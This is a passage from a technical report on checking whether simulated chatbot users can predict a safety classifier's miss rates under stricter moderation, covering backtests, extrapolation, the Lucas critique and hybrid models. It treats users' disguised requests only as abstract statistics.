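where m_sim and m_real are the simulated and real miss rates. On an equal mix of real and simulated messages, the best possible detector of simulated ones is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If TV is 0.05, it is right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet the simulator could still give a miss rate of 7% when the real one is 2%, because the few messages it gets wrong may be exactly those that the classifier misses.

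Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that seeming human and predicting outcomes were quite separate qualities in simulated customer-service users. To measure prediction, they grouped the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulators and with people. Among the 16 simulators in the main comparison, GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores for human-like style but the smallest gap in success rates, at 0.096. Several others were within the margin of error, so GPT-4o may not be the best predictor, but its artificial style didn't make it a bad one. In a smaller experiment with 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became more like people in being less polite and revealing less at the start, but the gap in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

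Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found a similar split when they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on projects such as apps and games. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

To compare error rates, the developer should use real messages that played no part in fitting the simulator and have the same reviewers label both sets. The rates should agree within each group of messages as well as overall, because errors can cancel in the overall rate. At the real disguised share of 15%, the running example's overall miss rate is 7.7%. A simulator that disguises 25% of requests, but so clumsily that the classifier misses only 25% of the disguised ones, would give nearly the same overall rate (7.75%). That agreement would disappear if the share of disguised requests changed.

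Another useful check is whether the simulator predicts how much the errors change between two known conditions. For example, Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one make of scanner, then generated versions of the test images as if another make had taken them. They compared the change in performance on these images with the change on real images from the other scanner. They also tested changing the patients' recorded sex, changing sex and scanner together, and changing the scanner in mammography. For comparison, they made simple edits to the original images, such as raising the contrast or sharpness.

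| Change tested | Correlation with real change: generated images | Correlation with real change: best simple edit | Direction correct: generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex (X-ray) | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex (X-ray) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

Generated images were clearly better than simple edits at predicting the direction of a change, but they were less reliable at predicting its size. For one mammography scanner, they greatly underestimated the drop in performance, and their average error was 0.031, only slightly lower than the best simple edit's 0.033.

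The high correlations are also of little help in choosing a classifier. When the X-ray scanner changed, performance fell on one make and rose on the other, and tests on the generated images predicted both directions. With 18 classifiers, nine per direction, this would give a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.53 even if the order within each group were random, and the actual figure was 0.49. The tests could therefore distinguish a harmful change of scanner from a harmless one, but there is no sign that they could identify which classifier would perform best after the change. Rank correlations were higher when sex changed (0.70) and when both changed (0.83), so the method may do better in those cases.

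The generator's training data included images from the target scanners, an advantage that a simulator of future users would lack. The changes the generator simulated were therefore within the range of data it was fitted to, and Stammel and colleagues make no claim about conditions that the data do not represent.

Comparisons of synthetic and real text often include too few real examples to show much. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for language models that answer questions from company documents, compares scores on 282 synthetic conflicts between documents with scores on 27 natural ones. The average differences on two core measures were 3.8 and 0.4 percentage points, and the paper calls the results statistically equivalent. But its confidence intervals are only known to lie within 20 points either way, which would be far too wide for a miss rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools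 that detect invented citations, is more careful about a similar comparison. It notes that a test may find no difference either because the data are similar or because there are too few examples.

The developer should decide how large a difference between the simulated and real miss rates is acceptable, and collect enough real messages to rule out a larger one. Measuring a real miss rate of 7.7% to within 3 points takes about 300 real violations. If 1% of messages are harmful, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen messages to find them.

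### Backtesting

A simulator may reproduce last month's error rates only because its developer adjusted it until it did. A backtest is harder to pass because the simulator has to predict error rates that played no part in building it. It has five steps:

1. Choose a past date and set aside everything recorded after it, including labels.
2. Build the simulator from the remaining data, and use a classifier that existed on that date or that could have been trained then.
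3. Write the scenario from what people knew at the time, such as measured trends, scheduled elections and planned policy changes.
4. Predict the classifier's miss rate and false alarm rate for a later period, with a margin of error.
5. Label a random sample of the messages that users really sent in that period, calculate the actual rates, and compare them with both the prediction and a no-change forecast.

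Developers should compare the simulator with a no-change forecast, which assumes that the last measured error rates will continue. Otherwise, the simulator can look accurate simply because the rates stayed the same. The no-change forecast can be hard to beat, as OpenAI found when it tested Deployment Simulation on GPT-5.4. Developers should therefore run backtests from several dates, including some shortly before a known change and some in periods of little change, and report all the results.

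The invented chatbot service has enough data for one small backtest. Suppose the developer goes back to when enforcement was 0.2 and the operator was about to raise it to 0.3. The disguised share had been measured twice by then, at 0.05 and 0.10, and a straight line through those points gives 0.15 after the change. With the miss rates on plain and disguised requests unchanged, the simulator predicts an overall miss rate of 7.7%, while the no-change forecast is 5.8%. The operator later measured a disguised share of 0.15 ± 0.02, which gives an actual miss rate of 7.7% ± 0.8 points, so the simulator's forecast was more accurate. But this backtest covers an enforcement increase of only 0.1, and the planned increase is six times as large.

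The hardest rule to follow is that the scenario may contain only what people knew at the time. In a backtest of the German newspaper's classifier starting from the end of 2019, a fair scenario would leave out the pandemic, however tempting it is to include it. The resulting error should be recorded, because scenarios about the future will also miss the next surprise.

### When the language model has seen the future

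A language model may leak later data into a backtest even if the developer sets all of that data aside. Suppose a backtest starts from January 2023 and uses a model trained in 2026 to write jailbreaks. The model's training data may include descriptions of "Developer Mode" and other tricks that spread during 2023, so it can produce attacks that nobody could have generated in January. The backtested prediction will then look better than a real forecast made with the same method. A judge model or classifier built on a recent language model can cause the same leak.

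Sometimes a simulator has been trained on the test conversations, as UserLM-8b had been in the study by Mehri and colleagues. Huang warns that the simulators he tested may have been trained on WildChat, although none reproduced a user's real next message. Testing on private logs reduces this risk, but a simulator's training data can still include later events, slang and jailbreaks from public sources.

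The safest remedy is to use only models whose training data ends before the backtest starts. This may mean using an older and weaker model, and the backtest then measures a different simulator from the one the developer plans to use. The developer can instead keep the current model and start the backtest after that model's training data ends, but this leaves only a short recent period to predict.

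Telling a recent model to ignore what it knows is unlikely to be enough. Huang told one simulator to use only knowledge that the user had shown. Before the instruction, the simulator pushed back against incorrect positions 41 percentage points more often than against correct ones. Afterwards, the difference was still 31 points. The task was different, but the result shows how poorly an instruction can stop a model from using what it has learned.

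### A backtest from inventory planning

None of the studies discussed here includes such a backtest of a misuse simulator, but there is a fairly complete one from retail. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) uses data from "a major retailer", presumably Amazon, where they all work. The retailer had twice introduced new software to decide how much stock to order. Warehouse planners needed to know how many goods would arrive under the new software, but all the historical data came from earlier ordering policies.

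The simulator replayed recorded demand, prices and delivery times, and let the new software place orders. Simulated stock levels followed from those orders. The researchers ran the simulator under many different warehouse capacity limits and trained a forecasting model on the results. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on real data from the earlier policies. They fitted both models before the test periods and measured the average percentage error on what arrived during those periods. The first deployment covered about 20,000 products for a year, and the second covered about 100,000 products for three months.

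| Deployment | Forecast based on | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Historical data | 15.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 16.0% |
| First | Simulator | 13.3% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| First | Simulator, corrected with early real data | 11.8% | 11.2% | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| Second | Historical data | 25.6% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 25.2% |
| Second | Simulator | 12.7% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
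| Second | Simulator, corrected with early real data | 12.6% | 13.0% | 6.9% | 9.7% |

The simulator-based forecasts had lower errors at every horizon. In the first deployment, the advantage was at most 3.1 percentage points, about the size of the margins of error, so it could be partly luck. In the second, it was 12.5 to 18.7 points. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues suggest that the new software differed more from its predecessors in the second case, which would make the historical data less useful. An operator would most want a simulator in that situation. However, the study doesn't include a no-change forecast, and the researchers ran it after both deployments had finished.

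The forecasts did well even though parts of the simulator fitted individual products poorly. In the first deployment, the researchers compared real and simulated values for each product and week, where a perfect simulator would have a slope of 1 and an R² of 1. The slope was about 0.70 for order quantities, with an R² of only 0.24, and almost exactly 1 for sales, with an R² of 0.92. The good fit for sales is limited evidence of the simulator's accuracy, because sales are the smaller of demand and available stock, and the simulator replayed real demand and, for this check, restarted from real stock levels every week. The poor fit for orders had a limited effect on the forecasts, probably because many errors on individual products cancelled out in the total. In the same kind of weekly check, total arrivals were within about 12% to 13% of the real figures.

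The last row for each deployment in the table includes a correction that the researchers applied once they had four weeks of real data. If Ĵ is the simulator-based forecast and J the quantity that really arrived, they fitted

J ≈ α + βĴ

to all the results so far, used the line to adjust the next forecast, and refitted it every week. The largest gain was in the second deployment, where the error three weeks ahead fell from 9.4% to 6.9%. The gains were uneven. For a second type of forecasting model, which added up separate predictions for each product, the correction raised the error one week ahead from 16.4% to 19.6% in the second deployment.

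### What does not carry over to adversarial users

The retailer's simulator could run the actual ordering software, so the retailer didn't have to guess how the software would react to new conditions. A misuse simulator has to model people whose reactions nobody has fully recorded. The retailer could also replay past demand because customers hardly respond to how much stock a shop orders. In the first deployment, which assigned products to the new software at random, demand and delivery times differed only slightly between those products and the others. Replaying harmful requests is less reliable because users may reword them in response to the classifier.

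Errors may not cancel in the same way either. A mistake about one product has little effect on a total over 20,000. But if someone posts a working disguise on a forum, thousands of users may copy it, and a simulator that lacks that disguise will be wrong about all of them.

Correcting the forecast with early data would be harder too. The retailer could count what arrived each week, whereas an operator has to find missed requests by having people label a sample of messages the classifier let through. A correction based on the first month's data also works only if the simulator's error stays roughly the same. Adversarial users may still be learning how to get around the classifier then, so the correction could be out of date by the time the operator has enough labels to calculate it.

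## What happens when a fitted component leaves its fitting range

All the checks described so far compare the simulator with recorded behaviour. In the invented chatbot service, the records cover enforcement levels from 0.1 to 0.3, but the operator needs the miss rate at 0.9. The component that sets the disguised share of harmful requests therefore has to extrapolate far beyond its fitting range. It can match every measurement inside that range and still be badly wrong at 0.9.

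### Two curves that fit the same data

The simplest description of the three measurements is a straight line, s = 0.5e. Another developer might expect disguises to spread faster as blocking becomes more common, because users share tricks, and choose the curve s = 0.3e + 0.6e². The table compares the two, with miss rates from the earlier formula m(s) = (1 − s) × 2% + s × 40%.

| Enforcement e | Measured s | s on the line | s on the curve | Miss rate, line | Miss rate, curve |
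|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.084 | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.144 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | None | 0.45 | 0.756 | 19.1% | 30.7% |

The line fits slightly better, but both the line and the curve stay within the measurement error at all three observed levels. The small backtest from e = 0.2 to e = 0.3 doesn't distinguish between them either, because the curve's prediction of 7.5% is well within the margin of error around the actual 7.7%. Their predicted miss rates differ by 0.2 percentage points at e = 0.3 and by 11.6 points at e = 0.9.

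An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow here. If the developer assumes a straight line through the origin and independent measurement errors, the 95% margin on s at e = 0.9 is about 0.05, which gives a miss rate of 19.1% ± 1.8 points. The curve's 30.7% is far outside that interval because the interval accounts only for uncertainty about the line's slope, and the larger uncertainty is whether the relation is linear.

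Collecting more data at the same three levels wouldn't settle the matter. Consider

s = 0.5e + 0.9(e − 0.1)(e − 0.2)(e − 0.3).

This curve passes exactly through all three measured values and stays within 0.0004 of the straight line between e = 0.1 and e = 0.3. At e = 0.9 it gives s = 0.75, almost the same as the other curve. Measurements at new levels would be more useful. At e = 0.4 the line gives 0.200 and the first curve gives 0.216, which are still too close to tell apart with an error of 0.02, but at e = 0.5 they give 0.25 and 0.30.

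The cost model puts some limits on the answer. In that model s = F(e), the share of harmful requests for which the ratio of effort to benefit, c/b, is below e. F can't fall as e rises and can't exceed 1, so if F was 0.15 at e = 0.3, it must be between 0.15 and 1 at e = 0.9. The miss rate is then between 7.7% and 40%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the shape of F.

### A bound on the simulator's error

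The example has a single doubtful component. For a simulator with several, a general bound shows how their errors combine.

Let P be the distribution of real future inputs with their correct labels, Q the distribution of simulated inputs with the labels used in the test, and ℓ(z) the classifier's loss on a labelled input z, with ℓ between 0 and 1. The real and simulated risks are the averages of ℓ under P and Q. As before, TV(P, Q) is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1,

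E_P[ℓ(Z)] = ∫₀¹ P(ℓ(Z) > u) du,

and the same holds for Q. For each value of u, the inputs with a loss above u form a set, so P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q) on that set. Averaging over u gives

|E_P[ℓ(Z)] − E_Q[ℓ(Z)]| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The same function ℓ appears on both sides because the developer runs the actual classifier on the simulated messages instead of modeling its responses. Errors in the simulator can therefore affect the result only through the inputs and their labels.

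Now suppose the simulator builds each labelled input in k steps, z₁ to z_k. These might be the user, the user's aim, whether the request is disguised, the text and the label. At step j the real process draws z_j from P_j and the simulator draws it from Q_j, and both distributions depend on the results of the earlier steps. Start with the real process and replace its components with simulated ones, one at a time and in order. When component j's turn comes, the simulator has already produced everything before it. The replacement therefore changes the overall distribution by at most

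ε_j = E_Q[TV(P_j, Q_j)],

where the average is over the earlier values z₁, …, z_{j−1} that the simulator produces. The steps after j are still the same on both sides, and passing two distributions through the same process can't move them further apart. After k replacements,

TV(P, Q) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k.

Suppose the curve is correct, the simulator uses the straight line, and every other component is perfect. The only error is then in the disguised share, and it grows about 50-fold, from 0.006 at e = 0.3 to 0.306 at e = 0.9, although the component has not changed. At e = 0.9, the bound allows the miss rate to be wrong by up to 30.6 points, because it has to cover a classifier that catches every plain request and misses every disguised one. The actual error is 11.6 points, because this classifier's miss rates on plain and disguised requests differ by only 38 points.

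Developers can seldom compute the bound, since each ε_j depends on what real users would do under future conditions. For text, ε_j is hard to estimate even under past conditions. A detector of simulated messages gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance, because a better detector might exist. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, even the hardest simulator to detect was recognisable 90.9% of the time, which implies a distance of at least 0.82. The resulting bound on the error in the miss rate is at least 82 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

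The bound still helps show where errors come from. A backtest measures a component's error on past inputs, but the bound depends on its error on inputs from the simulated future. Those inputs can be unusual even for a component that the scenario doesn't mention, such as the language model that writes a user's next message after a block. If blocks are independent, the chance that the service blocks three plain requests in a row is 0.3³ = 2.7% at the highest observed enforcement level and 0.9³ ≈ 73% at the planned one. Runs of blocks that were rare in the model's training data would therefore become typical.

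Because the errors add up, a large error in one component can also outweigh improvements in the others. If the disguised share is off by 0.3, reducing the wording error from 0.05 to 0.01 makes little difference to the bound.

### The Lucas critique

Economists debated the same problem in the 1970s. They used econometric models, which are sets of equations fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new government policies. As the encyclopedia article *Lucas Critique* explains, this practice assumed that the fitted equations would still hold after the policy changed. But the equations summarise decisions by people and firms, who may decide differently under a new policy.

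The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, one tended to be low when the other was high, so it seemed a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended partly on how much inflation people expected, and a government that deliberately kept inflation high would change those expectations.

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, concluded that model-based comparisons of policies were "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period" or in short-term forecasting. He thought the problem was only occasionally important for short-term forecasts themselves. Similarly, a simulator could accurately forecast next month's miss rate under the current policy and still be useless for comparing that policy with a much stricter one. Successful backtests from periods of constant enforcement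 would provide little evidence of how well the simulator predicts the effects of such a change.

The running example shows how a fitted relation can shift. So far the cost model has assumed that a disguise always works. Suppose instead that the service blocks a share e_d of disguised requests. A plain request is worth (1 − e)b to the user on average, and a disguised one is worth (1 − e_d)b − c. The user disguises the request when the second amount is larger, which gives

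c/b < e − e_d, and therefore s = F(e − e_d).

If e_d was zero throughout the observed period, the data would show a relation between s and e alone. If the new policy has e = 0.9 and also blocks 20% of disguised requests (e_d = 0.2), the disguised share s is F(0.9 − 0.2) = F(0.7). That is 0.35 instead of 0.45 if F follows the line, and 0.50 instead of 0.76 if it follows the curve. The relation s = 0.5e no longer holds, even though nobody's costs or aims have changed.

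The effort needed to disguise a request can change too. If a forum publishes ready-made disguises that halve it for everyone, users who would previously have waited until e = 0.6 will disguise their requests at e = 0.3. On the straight line, s at e = 0.3 would rise from 0.15 to 0.30. The fitted relation can therefore be wrong even at enforcement levels the operator has already measured.

### Modelling the stable parts separately

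One reply to Lucas is to separate the parts of behaviour that a policy changes from those it leaves alone. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, does this with versions of two established models of the American economy. It lets people's expectations respond to a new policy as economic theory predicts, rather than keeping them tied to past patterns, and then simulates different rates of growth in the money supply.

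The cost model similarly treats chatbot users' costs and benefits as stable and derives the disguised share from them, so a developer can at least calculate what happens when the service starts to block disguises. But this replaces a fitted relation with an assumption about how people decide. The economic paper assumes that people form their expectations rationally, and the cost model assumes that users know how often the service blocks each kind of request, which many won't.

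Developers can partly test whether a component is stable by estimating it separately under each past policy. For the chatbot service, they would compare the periods at e = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some parts of users' behaviour seem likely to be stable. People probably write in the same language under a stricter policy, and those who stay may want much the same things. To check whether users' aims change, reviewers could label the aims of a random sample of harmful requests from each period, including the blocked ones, and compare the proportions.

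The share of blocked users who try again is more doubtful. If it was 30% at all three levels, the developer can reasonably treat it as constant within that range. If it rose from 20% to 30% as enforcement increased, the developer would have to model the increase and again choose between a line and a curve. The effort needed to disguise a request is probably the least stable component, because it depends on how many working disguises other users have published. If newly blocked users need fewer attempts to find a disguise that works, that effort may be falling.

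This test has two weaknesses. First, the operator tightened its policy in steps, so any difference between the periods could be due to time rather than enforcement. Comparing groups of users who faced different enforcement in the same month would avoid that problem, if such groups exist. Second, a component that stayed constant from 0.1 to 0.3 may still differ at 0.9. The components most likely to be stable are also the ones that least affect the difference between 19.1% and 30.7%.

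### Evidence from hybrid models

Experiments on hybrid models, which combine known equations with components fitted to data, provide good evidence about extrapolation. Most of these experiments come from physics and medicine, where researchers can create conditions outside the training range and measure the errors.

Holt, Liu and van der Schaar (2024), in *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems*, had a language model propose the equations of a hybrid model, then fitted the equations' parameters to data. One of their tests used simulated lung tumours treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy. They trained several models on one range of patient states and tested them inside and outside that range.

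| Model | Mean squared error inside the range | Mean squared error outside the range | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.0087 | 0.085 | About 10 times |
| Neural network that learns rates of change | 0.0115 | 1.75 | About 150 times |
| Transformer | 0.026 | 11,900 | About 450,000 times |

Inside the range, the hybrid and the first neural network performed about equally, given their margins of error, so a developer who compared them only there would have had no reason to prefer either. Outside it, the network's error was about 20 times as large as the hybrid's. The data came from a published model of tumour growth that the language model may have seen in training, which would have given the hybrid an advantage. Even so, the hybrid's error rose tenfold outside the range.

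A hybrid model that includes known equations can still fail if one of its fitted parts fails. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, demonstrated this with three simulated physical systems. In one, a damped pendulum, the known equation described a pendulum without friction, and a neural network learned the effect of friction. Another network, the encoder, used the start of each swing to estimate the numbers to put into the equation. The encoder was trained only on the training range, so its estimates were poor outside that range, even though the equation remained valid there.

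Their remedy, expert augmentation, has four steps:

1. Train the hybrid model on the real data.
2. Ask experts for a wider but realistic range of values for the equation's parameters.
3. Generate artificial examples across that range, using the equation together with the learned correction.
4. Keep the correction fixed and retrain the encoder on the real and artificial examples together.

The table shows results for APHYNITY, one of the two hybrid methods they tested. The errors are mean squared errors, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

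| System and parameter | Training range | Test range | Error inside | Error outside | Error outside after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: frequency | 1.5–3.1 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.067 | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| Electrical circuit: inductance | 1–3 | 3–5 | 0.0018 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Reaction and diffusion: one diffusion rate | 0.001–0.002 | 0.002–0.004 | 0.055 | 2.7 | 0.055 |

In the diffusion system, going up to twice the highest training value made the error about 50 times as large. Augmentation removed this increase entirely, but it helped much less with the circuit, whose parameters are hard to work out from its behaviour. The other hybrid method, a type of autoencoder, gained nothing from augmentation on the circuit.

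Wehenkel and colleagues also tested the method on an existing set of videos of a real double pendulum, which loses energy as it swings. They trained on the slow final 16 seconds of each recording and tested on the fast first 12 seconds. Augmentation made the estimates of the initial speeds up to twice as accurate.

These successes depend on assumptions that a developer can't fully check. The artificial examples are correct only if the learned correction holds outside the range where the network learned it, which the researchers acknowledge they can't guarantee in general. In some tests they also moved the friction outside its training range. Augmentation still helped when the change was moderate, but it helped less as the change grew. The wider parameter range must also include the conditions that later occur. It did in the simulated tests because the researchers had designed both the range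 and the test conditions.

Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, study what happens when somebody intervenes in a system more strongly than before, which is closer to the operator's question. Their hybrid model corrects a known equation separately for the effect of the intervention and for everything else. In one experiment, the system was a rotating cylinder, but the equation described a simpler pendulum with all its mass at one point. The training data covered twisting forces from 10 to 12, and the test used forces from 12.5 to 13.5. Inside the training range, the hybrid model and a pure neural network performed about equally well. Outside it, both had larger errors, but the hybrid's were smaller than the network's. The equation alone did worst in both cases.

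Meir and colleagues' other experiment concerned doses of propofol, an anaesthetic. They took the characteristics of 12,155 hospital patients and simulated their responses to the drug with a detailed model based on about 1,000 people. The hybrid model's known equations came from an older, simpler model based on 24 healthy adults. They excluded everyone who was over 60 or had a body mass index above 30 from the training data, then measured how far each model's chosen dose was from the best one.

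| Patients | Most accurate | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | Neural network | Older equations |
| Over 60 or body mass index above 30 | Hybrid | Older equations |
| Over 60 and body mass index above 30 | Hybrid | Neural network |

The neural network ranked best on the first group and worst on the last, so a developer who chose a model by its results on familiar patients would have chosen the worst one for the patients least like them. The hybrid also had some advantage here. Patients over 60 were new to the neural networks but not to the older equations, which were based on 24 adults aged 26 to 81.

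### Why physical systems are easier to extrapolate

In all of these experiments, somebody already had equations that were roughly right outside the training range. Gravity acts the same way on a fast pendulum as on a slow one, but there is no comparable law for how many people will disguise a request when a chatbot blocks 90% of plain ones. In the formula s = F(e), F is unknown above e = 0.3, which is the only region that matters. If a developer used the straight line to generate artificial users at e = 0.9 and retrained the other components on them, those components would inherit any error in the line.

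Meir and colleagues warn that a hybrid model may do worse than a purely data-driven one if the prior knowledge is too poor. This could easily happen in a simulator of users, because most of its behavior comes from the fitted components. In the pendulum experiments, the fitted component corrected an equation that was already mostly right.

The propofol study also assumes that the intervention is fixed in advance and doesn't respond to the patient's state. A moderation service routinely violates this assumption, because whether it blocks a message depends on what the user writes, and what the user writes next depends on whether it blocked the last message. Unlike a physical system, users can also discuss the policy with each other and look for weaknesses in it.

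Experimenters can lift a pendulum higher to see what happens, but an operator can observe how users react to e = 0.9 only by blocking real people at that rate. The operator's first measurement may also be out of date within weeks as disguises spread.

Some of this work carries over. In another experiment, Holt, Liu and van der Schaar simulated an epidemic and introduced a lockdown that was absent from the training data. Their hybrid model could represent the lockdown with a change to one parameter, whereas the purely data-driven models needed new data. A simulator of users can be built in a similar way, with separate parameters for how often people retry, how much effort a disguise takes and how quickly tricks spread, so that the developer can change one without refitting the rest. The result is accurate only if someone knows which parameters the new policy will affect and roughly by how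 much.

### Stating a validated range

If good performance inside the fitting range doesn't extend beyond it, developers should at least say where the range ends. Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, proposes this for engineering simulations that start from a photograph or other measurement. He recommends using a simulation's numbers as measurements only within its "validation envelope", the conditions in which it has been checked against reality. Outside the envelope, he recommends relying only on the direction of an effect, its order of magnitude and its general trend. He considers it especially dangerous to use results from outside the envelope as if they came from inside, because people then trust wrong results that they would otherwise have treated as uncertain.

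This is a position paper without new data, and its advice may be too optimistic when applied to human behaviour. In the running example, the miss rate could fall if most of the users who would disguise their requests left the service instead, even though both curves show it rising. The effect of discounts reversed in this way at the American online retailer studied by Duan and colleagues. Knowing only the order of magnitude of a miss rate is also of limited use, since 19.1% and 30.7% have the same one.

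*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for learned world models, which generate video of how a scene would develop after a given action. Developers of self-driving cars have begun to test driving software in these generated worlds, although the worlds are themselves learned and unverified. The paper proposes five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones below it. The last column of the table adapts them to a simulator of chatbot users.

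| Level | Evidence for a driving simulator | Equivalent for a simulator of users |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic | The messages read like real ones |
| L1 | Different driving actions lead to suitably different videos | Simulated users respond differently when the service blocks them |
| L2 | Responses match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses other cases | Reactions match real ones for stated policies, languages and numbers of turns, and the simulator flags other cases |
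| L3 | Developers can trace a failure to the simulator or to the driving software | Developers can trace a wrong error rate to the simulated messages or to the classifier |
| L4 | Simulated results predict real ones within the stated conditions | Backtests predict real error rates within the stated conditions |

A developer who chooses a driving simulator for its realistic video may get one that follows commands less well. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips each. Vista's video was closer to real footage on both visual measures, but its cars carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona. Guessing would give 12.5%. The average distance from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 metres for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona.

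Two models are too few to show how often this happens, and their test procedures differed slightly. The comparison covers only the lower levels and the time limit from L2. It doesn't test whether either model can recognise unfamiliar conditions, and according to the paper, there are no general methods yet for doing this across different kinds of robot.

The paper's explanation for the problem applies closely to chatbots. A driving model learns from recordings in which human drivers chose the actions, so it has little data to support predictions about actions those drivers rarely took. Similarly, a user simulator learns from logs in which the old policy chose the responses, and those logs contain few long runs of blocks.

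The stated range should therefore describe what each component depends on. If a user's next message depends only on that user's own conversation, the few logged conversations with three blocks in a row are relevant evidence about e = 0.9. The developer can give them more weight, though people who kept trying under the old policy may be unusually persistent. If the next message also depends on tricks that other users have published, no conversation from the old period is a good guide.

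The range must also cover combinations of conditions. The logs may include many political messages, many messages in Arabic and many disguised requests, but no disguised political requests in Arabic. Separate ranges for topic, language and disguise would then wrongly suggest that the simulator had been tested on all three together.

Checking the range is easy for a quantity like enforcement, because 0.9 is outside 0.1 to 0.3. It is much harder for text, especially when a language model plays the user, because nobody can express the fitting range of text as an interval. One of two tools Oefinger and colleagues suggest is conformal prediction, which uses errors on known examples to set limits for new ones. Its guarantee requires the new examples to be exchangeable with the old, which roughly means that they come from the same source. A policy change can break that condition.

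The other tool is to build several models and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning. This would work in the running example if the models included both the line and the curve, whose values of s differ by only 0.006 at e = 0.3 but by 0.306 at e = 0.9. But several straight lines fitted to slightly different samples would agree closely at e = 0.9, and all would be wrong there if the true relationship were curved. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right unless they differ in structure.

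The developer of the invented service could fairly say that it has checked the disguised share at enforcement levels from 0.1 to 0.3, using messages from April to September 2026, with one successful backtest from 0.2 to 0.3. Under the stricter proposal, a single miss rate for e = 0.9 would therefore be inadmissible as evidence. That seems right, since the only reason to choose 19.1% over 30.7% is a preference for straight lines. Refusing to run the simulation at all would go too far, because the operator still has to choose a policy and can learn from how the results vary under different assumptions.

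## Whether simulated users react to change as real users do

When a language model simulates users, nobody can state the range of conditions its training data covered, so the developer has to judge the model by its output. The training text probably includes forum posts by people complaining about blocked messages, but few records of what the same person sent before and after a rule changed.

Lucas argued that an econometric model's good fit under the present policy is little evidence of how well it will fit under a different one. The same applies to simulated users, so the developer also needs to check whether their behaviour changes as much as real users' behaviour when conditions change.

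### Errors in level and errors in effect

Let A be 0 under the present policy and 1 under the new one, and let Y be some behaviour, such as whether a blocked user tries again. The real effect of the new policy is

Δ_real = E_real[Y | A = 1] − E_real[Y | A = 0],

where both averages are over the same population. Δ_sim is the same difference for simulated users. Effect fidelity is the agreement between these two changes, so the error is

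D = Δ_sim − Δ_real.

Now let b₀ and b₁ be the simulator's errors in level, meaning the simulated average minus the real one under each policy. Rearranging the terms gives

D = b₁ − b₀.

If the simulator is wrong by the same amount under both policies, the errors cancel and D is zero.

In an earlier example, 30% of blocked users tried again with a disguised request, and 13.8% of all users got through. Suppose the new policy would raise that 30% to 45% without changing the classifier's miss rates. The table compares two invented simulators.

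| | Try again, present policy | Try again, new policy | Get through, present policy | Get through, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 30% | 45% | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| Simulator with the right level but no effect | 30% | 30% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Simulator with the wrong level but the right effect | 10% | 25% | 5.9% | 11.8% |

The simulator with the right level passes every check on existing data, then underestimates the new figure by 5.9 points. The simulator with the wrong level fails those checks, but the developer can add its simulated increase of 5.9 points to the measured 13.8% and get nearly the new figure.

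This correction works only if the error is constant in percentage points. If the real rate rose from 30% to 45%, a simulator that always gave a third of the real rate would show a rise from 10% to 15%. The ratio would be right, but the increase would be 5 points instead of 15. Developers should therefore compare ratios as well as differences.

### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

The largest test of whether realistic simulations also estimate effects accurately is *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026), which used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11, such as writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task in which participants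 could work to have up to eight trees planted.

Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's profile and any intervention text, and predicted the participant's answers. Li and Ji measured realism by the average gap between simulated and real answers on a scale from 0 to 100. They also compared the simulated effect of an intervention (the difference in answers between people with and without it) with the real effect. Finally, they fitted two kinds of simple regression to the real data.

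| | Average error on answers | Average error on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

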